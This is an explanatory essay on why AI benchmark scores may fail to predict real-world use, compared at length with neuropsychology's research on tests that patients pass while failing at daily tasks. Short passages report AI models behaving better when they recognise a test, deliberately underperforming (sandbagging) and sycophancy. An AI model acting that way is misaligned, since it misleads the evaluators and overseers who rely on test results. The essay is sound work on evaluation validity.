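# Why AI benchmarks may not predict performance in real use

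## What benchmarks and ecological validity are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside researchers use to compare AI systems. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, journalists and governments take the scores as evidence of how the model will do in deployment, when people or organisations use it and the results have real consequences. Clinical neuropsychologists, who test people with brain injuries and other brain disorders, have faced a similar problem since at least the 1980s. They have to use structured tests, run in a controlled setting, to advise on whether someone can hold a job, handle money or live alone.

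Even a small difference between the test and the use can change a score. Testers often send questions through an API, which lets a program send text directly to a model, whereas most of the public use a chat website or app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems both ways on the same questions from nine benchmarks. Answers through the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as that between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The API answers were not more accurate in every case, and some of the difference may come from mismatched versions, since companies do not generally disclose exactly which version of a model answers in the chat window. Still, the two conditions were nearly as similar as a test and its use can be, because the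 questions and grading stayed the same. In ordinary use, the questions and the standard for a good answer change too.

### How a benchmark works

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon of interest. Its worked example is GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match. A tester sends the model the text of one problem (the input), the model writes a reply, and a program compares the final number in the reply with the stored answer. The benchmark score is the share of problems where the two match, so a model that gets 950 out of 1,000 right scores 95%. A program that scores answers without human judgement is called an automatic grader. For programming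 tasks, it usually runs software tests on the model's code.

An average score doesn't show how serious a model's errors are. A score of 95% is the same whether the other 5% were slips or serious blunders. The choice of problems matters at least as much. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

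A review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 found that 81% used exact matching for at least part of the score, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. That share has probably risen since, because test-makers have begun to build benchmarks from tasks that people are paid to do.

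Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions with tools to finish a task. An agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so the same model may score differently in another scaffold.

### Capability tests and safety tests

A capability test measures what a system can do when its testers set it up to do its best. Elicitation is the effort they put into prompts, tools and computing time to draw out that best performance. A success shows that the system can do the task. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or more computing time might have led to success. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that the results of tests for dangerous abilities depend so heavily on the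 prompt and the chosen examples that it is hard to prove a system cannot do something.

A safety test checks whether a system behaves harmfully or could help someone do harm. Some safety tests measure capability, such as whether the system could help someone build a weapon, and for these the tester wants the system's best effort. Others measure what Bengio and colleagues call propensity, how a model tends to behave, so the tester wants to see its ordinary behavior. Wang and colleagues' set includes a propensity test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Each item pairs an online post asking who was in the wrong in a dispute with a rewritten version that reverses the moral position. A model that sides with the poster both times counts as sycophantic.

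Test recognition is a particular problem for propensity tests. It occurs when a model detects, or states in its output, that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its score may not reflect how it behaves outside tests.

People use capability scores to rank models, report on them and decide which to buy. Companies use safety tests to help decide whether and how to release a model. In 2025, several developers put extra safeguards on new models because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks that year, which set out the precautions they plan to take as their models become more capable. An inflated capability score may lead a buyer to waste money, but a company that underestimates a model's dangerous capabilities could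 release it without precautions that it needed.

### Construct validity

Reasoning ability is a construct, a quantity that can't be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which can be. Construct validity is whether a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's original account, published in 1955, relies on patterns of agreement between tests. Scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity.

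A benchmark can lack construct validity without its scores showing it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment in which Asadi and colleagues got models to the top of chest X-ray question-answering benchmarks without giving them the X-rays. Something in the wording of the questions probably gave the answers away. A high score on those benchmarks therefore doesn't prove that a model can read an X-ray. Only 53% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review offered any evidence of construct validity.

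### Ecological validity

Ecological validity, in its broad current sense, is how far conclusions from a test hold in everyday settings. The term originally had a much narrower meaning. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, coined it in the 1940s for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the thing in the world it indicates. If softer pears are usually riper, softness has high ecological validity as a cue to ripeness. This definition does not concern whether an experiment resembles daily life.

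Brunswik had a separate idea, representative design, for the problem of generalising from experiments. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, explains it as ordinary sampling theory, in which researchers may generalise only to the circumstances they have sampled. Psychologists already applied this rule to people, but Brunswik complained that they ignored it for situations. Hammond recalls a prominent study of how examiners affect the people they examine, which had a large sample of subjects but only two examiners. Similarly, a benchmark with thousands of questions from a single exam gives a precise estimate of performance on that exam but little basis for generalising to anything else.

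Later writers conflated Brunswik's two ideas. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the psychologist Martin Orne with adapting the term to mean generalisation beyond the laboratory, and defends both meanings as legitimate. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, are more critical. They find that researchers seldom state which definition they mean and often use the term to dismiss experiments they dislike. They recommend naming the specific setting instead. For example, they would describe a study of where people look while baking a cake together as a study of cake-baking attention, not "real-world" attention.

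Neuropsychologists adopted the term in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and they use it most often for tests of executive functions, the mental processes that set goals, plan, and start, switch between and monitor actions. People depend on these processes for everyday jobs such as cooking or paying bills. In one chapter of a 1996 textbook on ecological validity, Robert Sbordone defined it as a predictive relationship between a patient's test performance and behaviour in real-world settings. In another chapter, Michael Franzen and Karen Wilhelm divided it into verisimilitude and veridicality. Verisimilitude is how closely a test resembles the real task. Veridicality is how well test scores predict a measured real-world outcome, which is close to predictive validity.

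Neuropsychologists never settled on one meaning of "ecological validity". *Conceptualization of the term "ecological validity" in neuropsychological research on executive function* (Suchy, DesRuisseaux and colleagues, 2024) reviews 90 articles on supposedly ecologically valid tests of executive functions. About a third used the term to mean that a test predicts daily functioning, and another third to mean that it also resembles everyday tasks. The rest were unclear or meant something else. Only 28 articles gave a formal definition. One team whose definition required prediction still called its test ecologically valid after finding no association with either of two measures of daily functioning. Suchy and colleagues want authors to define the term or replace it.

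AI researchers have inherited the confusion over what ecological validity means. Wang and colleagues define it as the extent to which test performance predicts behaviour in real-world settings. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* defines it as the extent to which benchmark tasks resemble real workflows, and cites Brunswik, who meant something else by the term. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) defines it as generalisation to the real situation, but assesses it by how realistic the content and style of the test items are. This works only if tests that resemble the real situation also predict performance in it.

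### Why resemblance and prediction come apart

People judge a test's resemblance to the real task by comparing the two, but establishing its predictive validity requires data on what happens outside the test. Horan, Moore and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* and warn that greater resemblance does not guarantee greater predictive validity.

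*Neuropsychology and the Prediction of Everyday Functioning* (Marcotte, Schmitter-Edgecombe and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which Ziemnik and Suchy used weekly pill counts to measure how accurately people managed their own medication. A motor-sequencing task with no obvious connection to medicine predicted the pill counts better than a laboratory pillbox task, which was about as lifelike as such a test can be.

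Highly artificial experiments can also yield results that hold in ordinary life. Kvavilashvili and Ellis (2004), in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, describe an 1897 experiment in which Adolf Jost had people learn lists of nonsense syllables. Recall was three times as good when 24 repetitions were spread over twelve days as when they were spread over three. Later researchers found the same advantage for spaced practice with school spelling lists and with postal workers learning to type postcodes. Kvavilashvili and Ellis admit that such follow-ups are rare, so this example doesn't justify trusting artificial tests in general without checking each one against the real-life outcome.

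### Correlation and variance explained

Researchers usually report predictive validity as a correlation coefficient, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At *r* = 1, the outcome rises in a perfect straight line with the test score, and at *r* = 0 there is no straight-line relation. The square of *r* is the variance explained, the share of the variation in outcomes that a straight-line prediction from the test score accounts for. If *r* = 0.19, then *r*² = 0.036, so the test explains about 4% of the variance, and the other 96% reflects other factors, including measurement error.

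If two people are picked at random, and scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, a correlation of *r* = 0.19 means that the person with the higher test score will also have the better outcome about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. With *r* = 0.9, it would be about 86 times. Horan and colleagues put the typical correlation between traditional cognitive tests and real-world functioning in schizophrenia at 0.20 to 0.30, which is 4% to 9% of the variance. Correlations of this size are useful in research on large groups but don't help much in deciding about one patient.

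A correlation also doesn't show whether benchmark scores match the level of performance in use. Suppose ten AI systems each score exactly 20 points higher on a benchmark than they do in use. The correlation is 1, so a buyer can rely on the benchmark to pick the best of the ten. But the benchmark could mislead the buyer about whether any of them is good enough, because every score is 20 points too high.

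### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a system's performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Their report draws on more than 100 experts and on evidence published before December 2025. They attribute part of the gap to benchmarks that do not measure the capability they are meant to, and part to data contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions. They also point out that testers cannot foresee every use or every way a system could fail.

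In one example, researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further) to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

According to the report, controlled tests often overestimate how useful a system is in practice, and most of its evidence points in that direction. For example, a software project's maintainers may reject code that passes every automatic test. But tests can also understate performance, so "does not reliably predict" is more accurate than "overstates". In experiments, researchers have observed models performing worse in tests than in other settings, which they call sandbagging. Scores can also be too low for more ordinary reasons, such as weak elicitation or a strict answer format that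 causes a model to fail a question it could otherwise answer.

Marcotte and colleagues note that human patients, too, can do better or worse in daily life than their laboratory results suggest. Some do better because they have found ways to compensate, and others do worse because the places where they live and work are full of distractions that the testing room lacks.

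## Patients who pass tests and fail at everyday tasks

Neuropsychologists began to worry about ecological validity partly because of a few patients with damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. These patients did well on tests but badly at work and at home.

### Patient EVR

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, a successful accountant. At 35 he had an operation to remove a large meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain) from beneath his frontal lobes. Afterwards he scored above average on the Wechsler scales, the standard tests of adult intelligence and memory.

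Goel, Grafman and colleagues (1997), in *A study of the performance of patients with frontal lobe lesions*, quote Eslinger and Damasio's account of what happened next. EVR returned to accounting after three months. He soon went into a home-building business with a former co-worker of doubtful reputation, whom their company had fired. The business failed and EVR went bankrupt. He then worked as a warehouse labourer, a building manager and an accountant, and each employer fired him. Employers complained that he was late and disorganised, although his basic skills, manners and temper were fine. His marriage deteriorated, and he ended up living with his parents.

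Small decisions took up much of his time. He needed two hours to get ready for work, and on some days he did little except shave and wash his hair. Choosing a restaurant could take hours, because he drove to each one to see how busy it was. He kept dead houseplants and six broken fans.

None of this contradicts his test scores, because the Wechsler scales were not designed to measure everyday behavior such as getting to work on time. But similar patients often also pass tests of executive functions, such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In that test, the examiner says only "right" or "wrong" after each card, and the patient has to work out the sorting rule and notice when it changes. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Tranel and colleagues write in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*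 that patients with damage there often, and perhaps typically, perform normally on such tests. Some patients fail them, but some of those with the worst problems in daily life have excellent results. Tranel and colleagues cite the 1985 report as an example.

### Shallice and Burgess's three patients

Eslinger and Damasio could describe EVR's difficulties, but clinicians had no good way to measure them. According to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess explained this by noting that standard tests rarely require people to organise their behaviour for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks. They devised two tests that do, the Six Element Test and the Multiple Errands Test.

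Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, tested three patients with head injuries that involved the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, but had severe difficulty with new tests made up of fairly simple tasks, even though these tests lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. Typically, the patients spent too long on individual tasks.

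Only two of the three patients in the original study showed the full pattern of doing well on a range of older tests of frontal-lobe function and failing the new ones. Later summaries tend to omit this. *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* (Alderman, Burgess and colleagues, 2003) describes all three as high-IQ patients with no other impairment on executive tests.

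### How the two tests work

The Six Element Test has two versions each of three simple tasks, which are naming pictures, arithmetic and dictation. The examiner explains the rules and sets a time limit, which was 15 minutes in the close copy of the test that Tranel and colleagues ran at the University of Iowa. One rule is that a person may not do the two versions of the same task one after the other. The person can start with any task. In Iowa the examiner left the room and watched through a one-way window, so nobody told the person when to move on.

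*The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke*, which used an adapted version, scored how many tasks people attempted while following the rules. Under this scoring, the best plan is to spend about two and a half minutes on each of the six tasks. Someone who names pictures for ten minutes may get every picture right and still score badly. A patient with a good IQ can do any of the tasks, so a low score mostly reflects a failure to switch between them.

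In the Multiple Errands Test, people have to organise their own errands in a real shopping area. Shallice and Burgess used Lamb's Conduit Street, near the National Hospital in London. Most errands were easy, such as buying a brown loaf or a packet of fruit pastilles. For others, the person had to work out how to get a piece of information, such as which place in Britain had been coldest the day before. One rule was to spend as little money as possible. The Iowa version, in a shopping mall, had eleven tasks: six purchases, four facts to find and one check-in with the examiners.

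The errands aren't listed in the order of the best route. Someone who works down the list may walk back and forth until time runs out, so people do better if they group errands by where the shops are. In later versions, they carry the list and the rules with them, so a patient who leaves out an errand hasn't necessarily forgotten it.

Observers follow the person and record four kinds of error. An inefficiency is a poor way of doing something, such as walking past the bakery and having to come back for the bread. A rule break might be buying an expensive loaf when the shop has a cheaper one on the shelf. An interpretation failure is a misunderstanding of a task, such as looking up today's coldest place when the task is to find yesterday's. A task failure is an errand the person never does or doesn't complete properly.

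### What the examiner supplies

The most common explanation for patients like EVR is that the examiner organises the task for them. In the card sorting test, the examiner tells the patient the goal and when to start, presents the cards in order, says after each choice whether it was right, and decides when the test is over. The patient still has to find the rule, which is not trivial. When EVR was choosing a restaurant, he had to decide for himself what would be good enough and when to stop comparing.

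The neurologist Marsel Mesulam suggested in 1986 that the structure of an office visit might suppress the behaviour that gets these patients into trouble elsewhere. Goel and colleagues make the argument more formally, using a distinction that Walter Reitman drew in 1964. Reitman described a problem by its starting state, its goal and the permitted ways of getting from one to the other. In a well-structured problem, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where people move disks between pegs, all three are specified. In an ill-structured problem, some or all of this information is missing. Someone asked to design a toy aeroplane, for example, hasn't been told what material to use, how to shape it or whether the plane has to fly. Most planning in ordinary life is ill-structured, while most laboratory tests are well-structured.

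Goel and colleagues tested this with a household budget. Their subjects were ten men with prefrontal damage, eight of them Vietnam veterans with penetrating head injuries, and ten healthy people of similar age and education. The patients' average IQ was about 101. Each person had to help an imaginary young couple balance their budget, buy a home within two years, send their children to college in 15 to 20 years and retire in 35. Before planning, everyone answered questions about the couple's finances, and the experimenter pointed out any information they couldn't find. The experimenter also offered to do the calculations, so bad arithmetic or a misread balance sheet would not explain much of the difference between the groups.

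The patients handled the details of the problem adequately, but their overall plans were poor. They had trouble working without right answers or an official end point, and they had trouble judging their own progress. They always stopped before they had filled in the details and met all the goals.

EVR made the opposite mistake when he spent hours choosing a restaurant, and so did Shallice and Burgess's patients when they stayed too long on one task. In all these cases the patient had to judge when to stop, which an examiner normally does. Goel and colleagues suggest that four problems already recognised in such patients can explain their results, without a separate "planning" deficit. One is poor judgement of whether a plan is adequate and complete.

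### The office or the tests

Mesulam's suggestion leaves open whether being in the office masks the problem or the usual tests just don't measure the right things. If the office masks it, clinicians have to observe patients elsewhere. Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2009) fault the tests. They argue that the foremost part of the prefrontal cortex supports abilities that clinicians don't routinely assess, such as multitasking, remembering to do something later, and working out what other people are thinking. They want new tests based partly on watching people outside the office, but see no reason in principle why clinicians couldn't give those tests in the office. The 1991 results support them, since all three patients failed the Six Element Test, which doesn't require leaving the office.

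The Iowa results are less favourable to this view. Tranel and colleagues compared nine patients with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain with eight who had other prefrontal damage, 17 with damage elsewhere and 20 healthy people. The three patient groups did not differ significantly on card sorting or other conventional tests, and none had an average score in the impaired range. On the Six Element Test, the ventromedial patients attempted an average of 3.7 of the six tasks and the healthy group 4.9, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.126). At the mall, however, the ventromedial patients made significantly more errors than the healthy people and the patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex.

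The errands in a real mall revealed a problem that the indoor Six Element Test did not clearly detect, but this is only weak evidence that the setting matters. With nine patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference on the indoor test, and the errands differ from it in much more than location. Tranel and colleagues were also unsure whether the two new tests were worth using routinely, because both took a lot of time and effort and might not add enough to what conventional tests already show.

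### Intentions without a cue

Shallice and Burgess had a narrower explanation for their own patients. They ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation, and argued that the patients could form an intention but couldn't reactivate it after a delay unless something in front of them signalled it. In the Six Element Test, each picture prompts the patient to name it, but nothing on the page prompts them to stop and do some arithmetic. They have to remember to switch at the right moment while doing something else. In most conventional tests, the examiner's next instruction tells them when to switch. If Shallice and Burgess are right, a patient might repeat all the rules when asked and still not act on them.

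Their explanation draws on a model called the Supervisory Attentional System. According to the model, people carry out routine actions more or less automatically, and a slower, more flexible system takes over when a situation is unfamiliar and calls for planning or monitoring. Damage to the slower system could leave someone able to do each errand but unable to coordinate them.

This explanation works less well for EVR. A lost intention might explain why he was late for work, but it's hard to see how it would explain going into business with a man of doubtful reputation. He and the 1991 patients may not have had the same disorder. Tranel and colleagues point out that the 1991 descriptions of the injuries are too brief to establish whether the damage included the ventromedial region. Burgess and other colleagues later linked a similar multitasking test to other parts of the prefrontal cortex,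 but found no link to the ventromedial region.

### Strategy application disorder

*Strategy application disorder* (Burgess, 2000) is named after a condition in which people are disorganised, absent-minded and bad at planning and making decisions in everyday life, despite normal results on traditional tests. The condition usually follows frontal-lobe damage. Burgess argues that the typical difficulty is multitasking. Cooking a meal, for example, requires leaving the sauce to check the oven and then remembering to come back.

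Burgess also reports studies in which people's performance on multitasking tests did not match their performance on two of the most widely used executive tests, card sorting and verbal fluency (listing as many words as possible that start with a given letter). He concludes that executive functions can't be a single ability. If he is right, a clinician can't assume that a patient who sorts cards well will also cope with several tasks at once.

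The older tests may have gaps because of how they were developed. Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2006), in *The case for the development and use of “ecologically valid” measures*, argue that many were adapted from procedures that arose almost by coincidence, from theories researchers no longer favour. They recommend starting instead from what people have to do in daily life, and give the Multiple Errands and Six Element tests as examples.

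By definition, patients with strategy application disorder have normal results on traditional tests, so those tests missed all of them. Finding more such patients would therefore not show how often the tests miss people.

Few cases have been published, and Burgess says that good ones are rare. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, a review of research on the frontmost part of the brain, also finds very few reports of patients with damage confined to that area. One of its examples is an architect with somewhat wider damage, who scored average or better on a wide range of tests but could no longer produce designs and had to retire. The number of published cases is a poor guide to the number of patients. Doctors are more likely to write up a striking case than an ordinary one, which would make the problem look more common or more severe than it is. But a patient with normal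 test results may never be referred for further study.

One well-documented patient, EVR, is enough to show that good test scores don't guarantee a normal daily life. But case reports like this can't show how often patients who pass the tests have trouble later. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients and 500 pass. If three of those 500 are reported as unable to hold a job, they might be the only three, or there might be 250 like them. Such reports also leave out people who fail the tests but manage well, and those people matter just as much in judging how well the tests predict daily functioning.

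Such patients can exist even when the tests are very good. If scores correlated with daily functioning at *r* = 0.9, the person with the better score would still function worse day to day in about 14 of every 100 randomly chosen pairs of people.

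## Group studies of how well tests predict daily functioning

To find out how often test scores mislead, researchers have to test a group of people, measure how well each copes with daily life, and see how closely the two agree. They usually measure coping with a questionnaire. The patient, or a parent, teacher or someone else who knows the patient well, rates how often the patient forgets plans, acts on impulse or leaves things unfinished.

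*Do performance-based measures and ratings of executive function assess the same construct?* (Toplak, West and Stanovich, 2013) reviewed 20 studies of this kind, 13 of children and seven of adults. The studies reported 286 correlations between executive tests and ratings of executive function. The median correlation was 0.19, which means about 4% of the variance was shared, and only 68 (24%) were statistically significant. If the tests and ratings were unrelated, about 14 would have been significant by chance, so there is some relation, but it is very weak for two measures that are supposed to capture the same thing.

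Toplak and colleagues conclude that a test reflects how efficiently someone's cognitive abilities work, while a rating reflects how successfully that person pursues goals.

### Best and typical performance

Work psychologists have long made a similar distinction. Lee Cronbach sorted hiring tests into tests of maximum performance, which measure how well people can do at their best, and tests of typical performance, which measure what they ordinarily do. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the idea to work itself in 1988. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) lists their three conditions for maximum performance, none of which holds on an ordinary working day: people know that someone is evaluating them, they have been told to try hard, and the session is short enough for them to stay focused.

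A neuropsychologist's office usually meets all three conditions. The same distinction separates capability tests of AI systems from propensity tests.

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli predicted that when everyone is trying hard, differences in performance mostly reflect ability. In ordinary work, differences in effort matter as well. Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this with 138 students, who looked up prices in the online catalogues of two computer hardware retailers. Eight other students found the work so dull that they left. Each student worked alone for an hour and a half on a computer with games and open internet access. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came back, watched for five minutes and left. The computer recorded the student's actions throughout.

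Students spent 82% of their time on the task while the experimenter was watching, compared with 70% before the visit and 59% after it. They entered 0.87 correct prices per minute during the visit, compared with 0.65 before and 0.70 after. Effort declined during both unwatched periods but held steady during the visit. Output didn't fall along with effort in the last period, probably because the students had found better ways to search.

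The students who did best while watched also tended to do best when left alone. Output during the visit correlated at 0.65 with output before it and at 0.49 with output after it. Even these figures probably understate the agreement, because five minutes is a small and noisy sample of anyone's work. Psychologists describe noise with a number called reliability, which is 1 for a perfectly consistent measure and 0 for one that is all noise. The standard formula is

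observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

The reliabilities here were about 0.7, so even a perfect relation would have produced a correlation of only about 0.7. Correcting for noise raises the two correlations to roughly 0.90 and 0.72. Being watched made the students work considerably faster but changed their ranking much less.

The agreement looks weaker when researchers pool many studies. One meta-analysis put the correlation between typical and maximum job performance at 0.42. At that level, if two workers are picked at random, the one with the higher maximum performance will also have the higher typical performance about 64 times in 100. Ability was more closely related to maximum than to typical performance, as Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli had predicted. Task complexity, the type of performance measure and the setting all made a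 meaningful difference, but none of the several time-related factors examined did. This is some evidence against the idea that short tests mislead simply because they are short.

Researchers disagree about how well ability tests predict ordinary performance at work. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007) reports that, among 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees, general mental ability was related to maximum but not typical performance. Klehe and Latham got a less discouraging result with 167 business students, whose classmates rated their teamwork on the same scale under typical and maximum conditions. Measures of knowledge and skill predicted performance in both conditions, while measures of motivation predicted only typical performance. The difference between the conditions was mild, since the "maximum" period lasted five days. Only 79 of the students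 had taken the motivation measures.

Sackett wrote in 2007 that a fair comparison of typical and maximum performance has to measure both in the same way, at the same level of detail and at the same time, and that field studies generally don't. Laboratory studies can, but they are too short to show how someone performs over months. The 0.42 may therefore partly reflect differences in how the two were measured, as well as differences between people's best and usual work.

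In neuropsychology, effort also explains only part of the gap between test results and daily functioning. It can explain why a healthy person does better in an hour of testing than in an average week, but not the failures of Shallice and Burgess's patients. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor motivation, and the patients failed new tests even while under observation.

### Ratings as a measure of daily life

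Toplak and colleagues' correlations may also be low because the ratings are wrong. A rating depends on what the rater happens to see and what they consider normal. A parent with one very organised child, for example, may judge the other harshly.

Buchanan (2015), in *Self-report measures of executive function problems correlate with personality*, found that people's reports of their own executive problems were related to their personality and not to their test performance. This suggests that a questionnaire about executive problems can measure something other than executive functions. The reports could still be accurate, because personality affects how people live, and a careless person may really pay bills late. The samples were non-clinical, so patients might differ.

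*A comparison of commercially available parent and teacher rating* supports the same conclusion for children. The questionnaires' executive scales agreed with executive tests no better, and sometimes worse, than their scales for ordinary inattention or impulsivity did. The executive scales would be expected to agree better if they measured executive functions in particular. Ratings of academic difficulty agreed best with the tests, especially tests of working memory (holding information in mind while using it).

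When tests and ratings disagree, finding out which is inaccurate requires a third measure, an outcome that both are supposed to predict. School achievement is an obvious choice for children, but the way researchers measure it can favour either tests or ratings. Achievement tests resemble executive tests because children answer set questions in both, while a teacher's rating of schoolwork resembles a rating of attention, and the same teacher may fill in both. Soto, Kofler and colleagues (2020), in *Executive functioning rating scales*, therefore measured achievement both ways and used several executive tests and several raters. They treat the weak agreement between tests and ratings as evidence of a validity problem, and ask whether the rating scales are "ecologically valid or construct invalid".

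School studies suggest that tests and ratings both have some value. In *Cognitive and behavioral rating measures of executive function*, Gerst, Cirino and colleagues (2017) found only modest relations among measures of the same executive process, but stronger relations between those measures and academic results. Working memory was important for reading comprehension whether they measured it with tests or with ratings. In another study of 84 first and second graders, test performance and teachers' ratings both helped explain differences in spelling. Teachers' ratings added nothing to the tests for mathematics, and parents' ratings added nothing for either subject.

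The 0.19 is the agreement between two imperfect measures, so it is not a good estimate of how well executive tests predict daily life. Either measure could predict a third outcome better than it predicts the other. School results are an imperfect substitute for daily life, though, because a classroom provides much of the structure that patients like EVR seem to need.

### Several tests together, and the person's circumstances

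Clinicians rarely rely on a single test. Chaytor, Schmitter-Edgecombe and Burr (2006), in *Improving the ecological validity of executive functioning assessment*, evaluated four conventional tests as a group: card sorting, verbal fluency, the Trail Making Test (joining scattered numbers and letters in alternating order) and the Stroop test (naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour). Together, the tests explained 18% to 20% of the variance in everyday executive ability, as measured by two questionnaires.

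This is a smaller improvement on Toplak and colleagues' 4% than it seems. Four tests that each correlated at 0.19 with an outcome, and not at all with one another, would together explain about 14% of the variance. Real executive tests overlap, so they would probably explain less. Chaytor and colleagues' tests did somewhat better, but left about four-fifths of the variance unexplained.

How well a test predicts daily functioning also depends on who is in the sample. In a sample of 225 neurological patients and healthy people, a composite score from another executive battery explained 28% of the variance in ratings by people who knew them. Including both patients and healthy people usually makes prediction easier, because the differences between the two groups are large. A test may separate seriously ill people from healthy ones and still be almost useless for ranking the healthy ones, so comparing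 percentages from different samples is risky.

Chaytor and colleagues also measured how much thinking people's surroundings demanded of them and what strategies they used to compensate for their difficulties, neither of which any executive test covers. Adding these measures significantly increased the variance explained in daily functioning. Someone might cope better than another person with the same test score because a spouse handles the bills, for example, or because they write everything down.

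Suchy, Gereau Mora and colleagues (2023), in *It's complicated*, followed up the point about surroundings without relying on anyone's opinion of how well people were coping. They gave 52 older adults 18 everyday tasks to do at home over three weeks, such as paying bills or looking up information online. Participants had to do each task within a time window that changed daily. Every evening they also took two short executive tests and rated, from 0 to 100, how busy they had been compared with a typical day.

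People who reported busier days on average completed fewer tasks on time, whether their executive scores were high or low. Across the whole group, day-to-day changes in busyness did not matter more than the average level, although the researchers had expected them to. But people with weak executive scores did worse on the tasks if their busyness varied a lot. A model with age, education, sex, executive scores and both measures of busyness explained 32% of the variance in task scores. Letting the effect of day-to-day changes depend on executive scores raised this to 42%.

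In an earlier study, the same group found that a complicated daily life predicted poorer management of medication over the next eight weeks, but only for people whose executive scores were in the bottom 22%. That makes the newer result more believable. The extra 10 percentage points are still uncertain because they depend heavily on a few people. The harmful effect of variable busyness appeared only in the bottom 15% of the sample (eight people). At the top end, two people with low task scores produced an opposite effect, which the researchers found hard to interpret. With so few people and so many predictors, a new sample would probably give a lower figure than 42%.

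If the finding holds up, no test score by itself can predict how well someone will manage at home. A person with a mild weakness in executive function might cope well with a regular routine and badly without one, and the score would be the same in both cases.

### Lifelike tests against conventional tests

Many neuropsychologists hoped to improve prediction by making tests more like daily life. The best-known such test in clinical use is the Modified Six Elements Test, a version of Shallice and Burgess's test that belongs to a commercial battery. The rules are much the same, but people get only ten minutes. They score one point for each task they attempt, and lose one point for each rule they break and another if they spend over 271 seconds on any task. The maximum score is six.

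Articles routinely call this test ecologically valid, but only some studies found that it predicts daily functioning; others found that it doesn't. Most of the studies were small, with a median of about 48 participants.

Researchers at the University of Utah compared it directly with conventional tests in 93 adults aged 60 or over who lived independently. The conventional tests, which don't look much like running a household, came from a battery called the Delis-Kaplan Executive Function System (D-KEFS). They were its versions of the Trail Making, Stroop and verbal fluency tests, plus one in which people draw as many different designs as they can.

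The researchers measured daily functioning in three ways. Participants filled in a questionnaire about how independently they managed. In the laboratory, they did short timed tasks such as making change, finding food items on a shelf and reading the instructions on medicine bottles. Then, for three weeks, they did assigned tasks at home six days a week, such as paying a utility bill, cancelling a doctor's appointment or filling out a rebate form. The time window and the method of reporting back (email, telephone or post) changed daily. Participants earned points for punctuality and accuracy.

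The researchers expected the lifelike test to predict all three outcomes, but it correlated only with performance at home. The conventional tests correlated with all three outcomes, and adding them to the lifelike test improved the prediction of each. The lifelike test did not improve on the predictions made from the conventional tests alone.

| Measure of daily functioning | Did the lifelike test predict it on its own? | Variance the conventional tests added to the lifelike test |
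|---|---|---|
| Assigned tasks at home over three weeks | Yes | 12% |
| Timed everyday tasks in the laboratory | No | 25% |
| Questionnaire | No | 9% |

The conventional tests still predicted all three outcomes after the researchers controlled for age, education, depression, general cognitive status and the speed of simpler mental processes. When they examined each conventional test separately, nine of the twelve correlations with the outcomes were significant even after controlling for the lifelike test, so the conventional tests' advantage does not seem to come only from comparing four tests with one.

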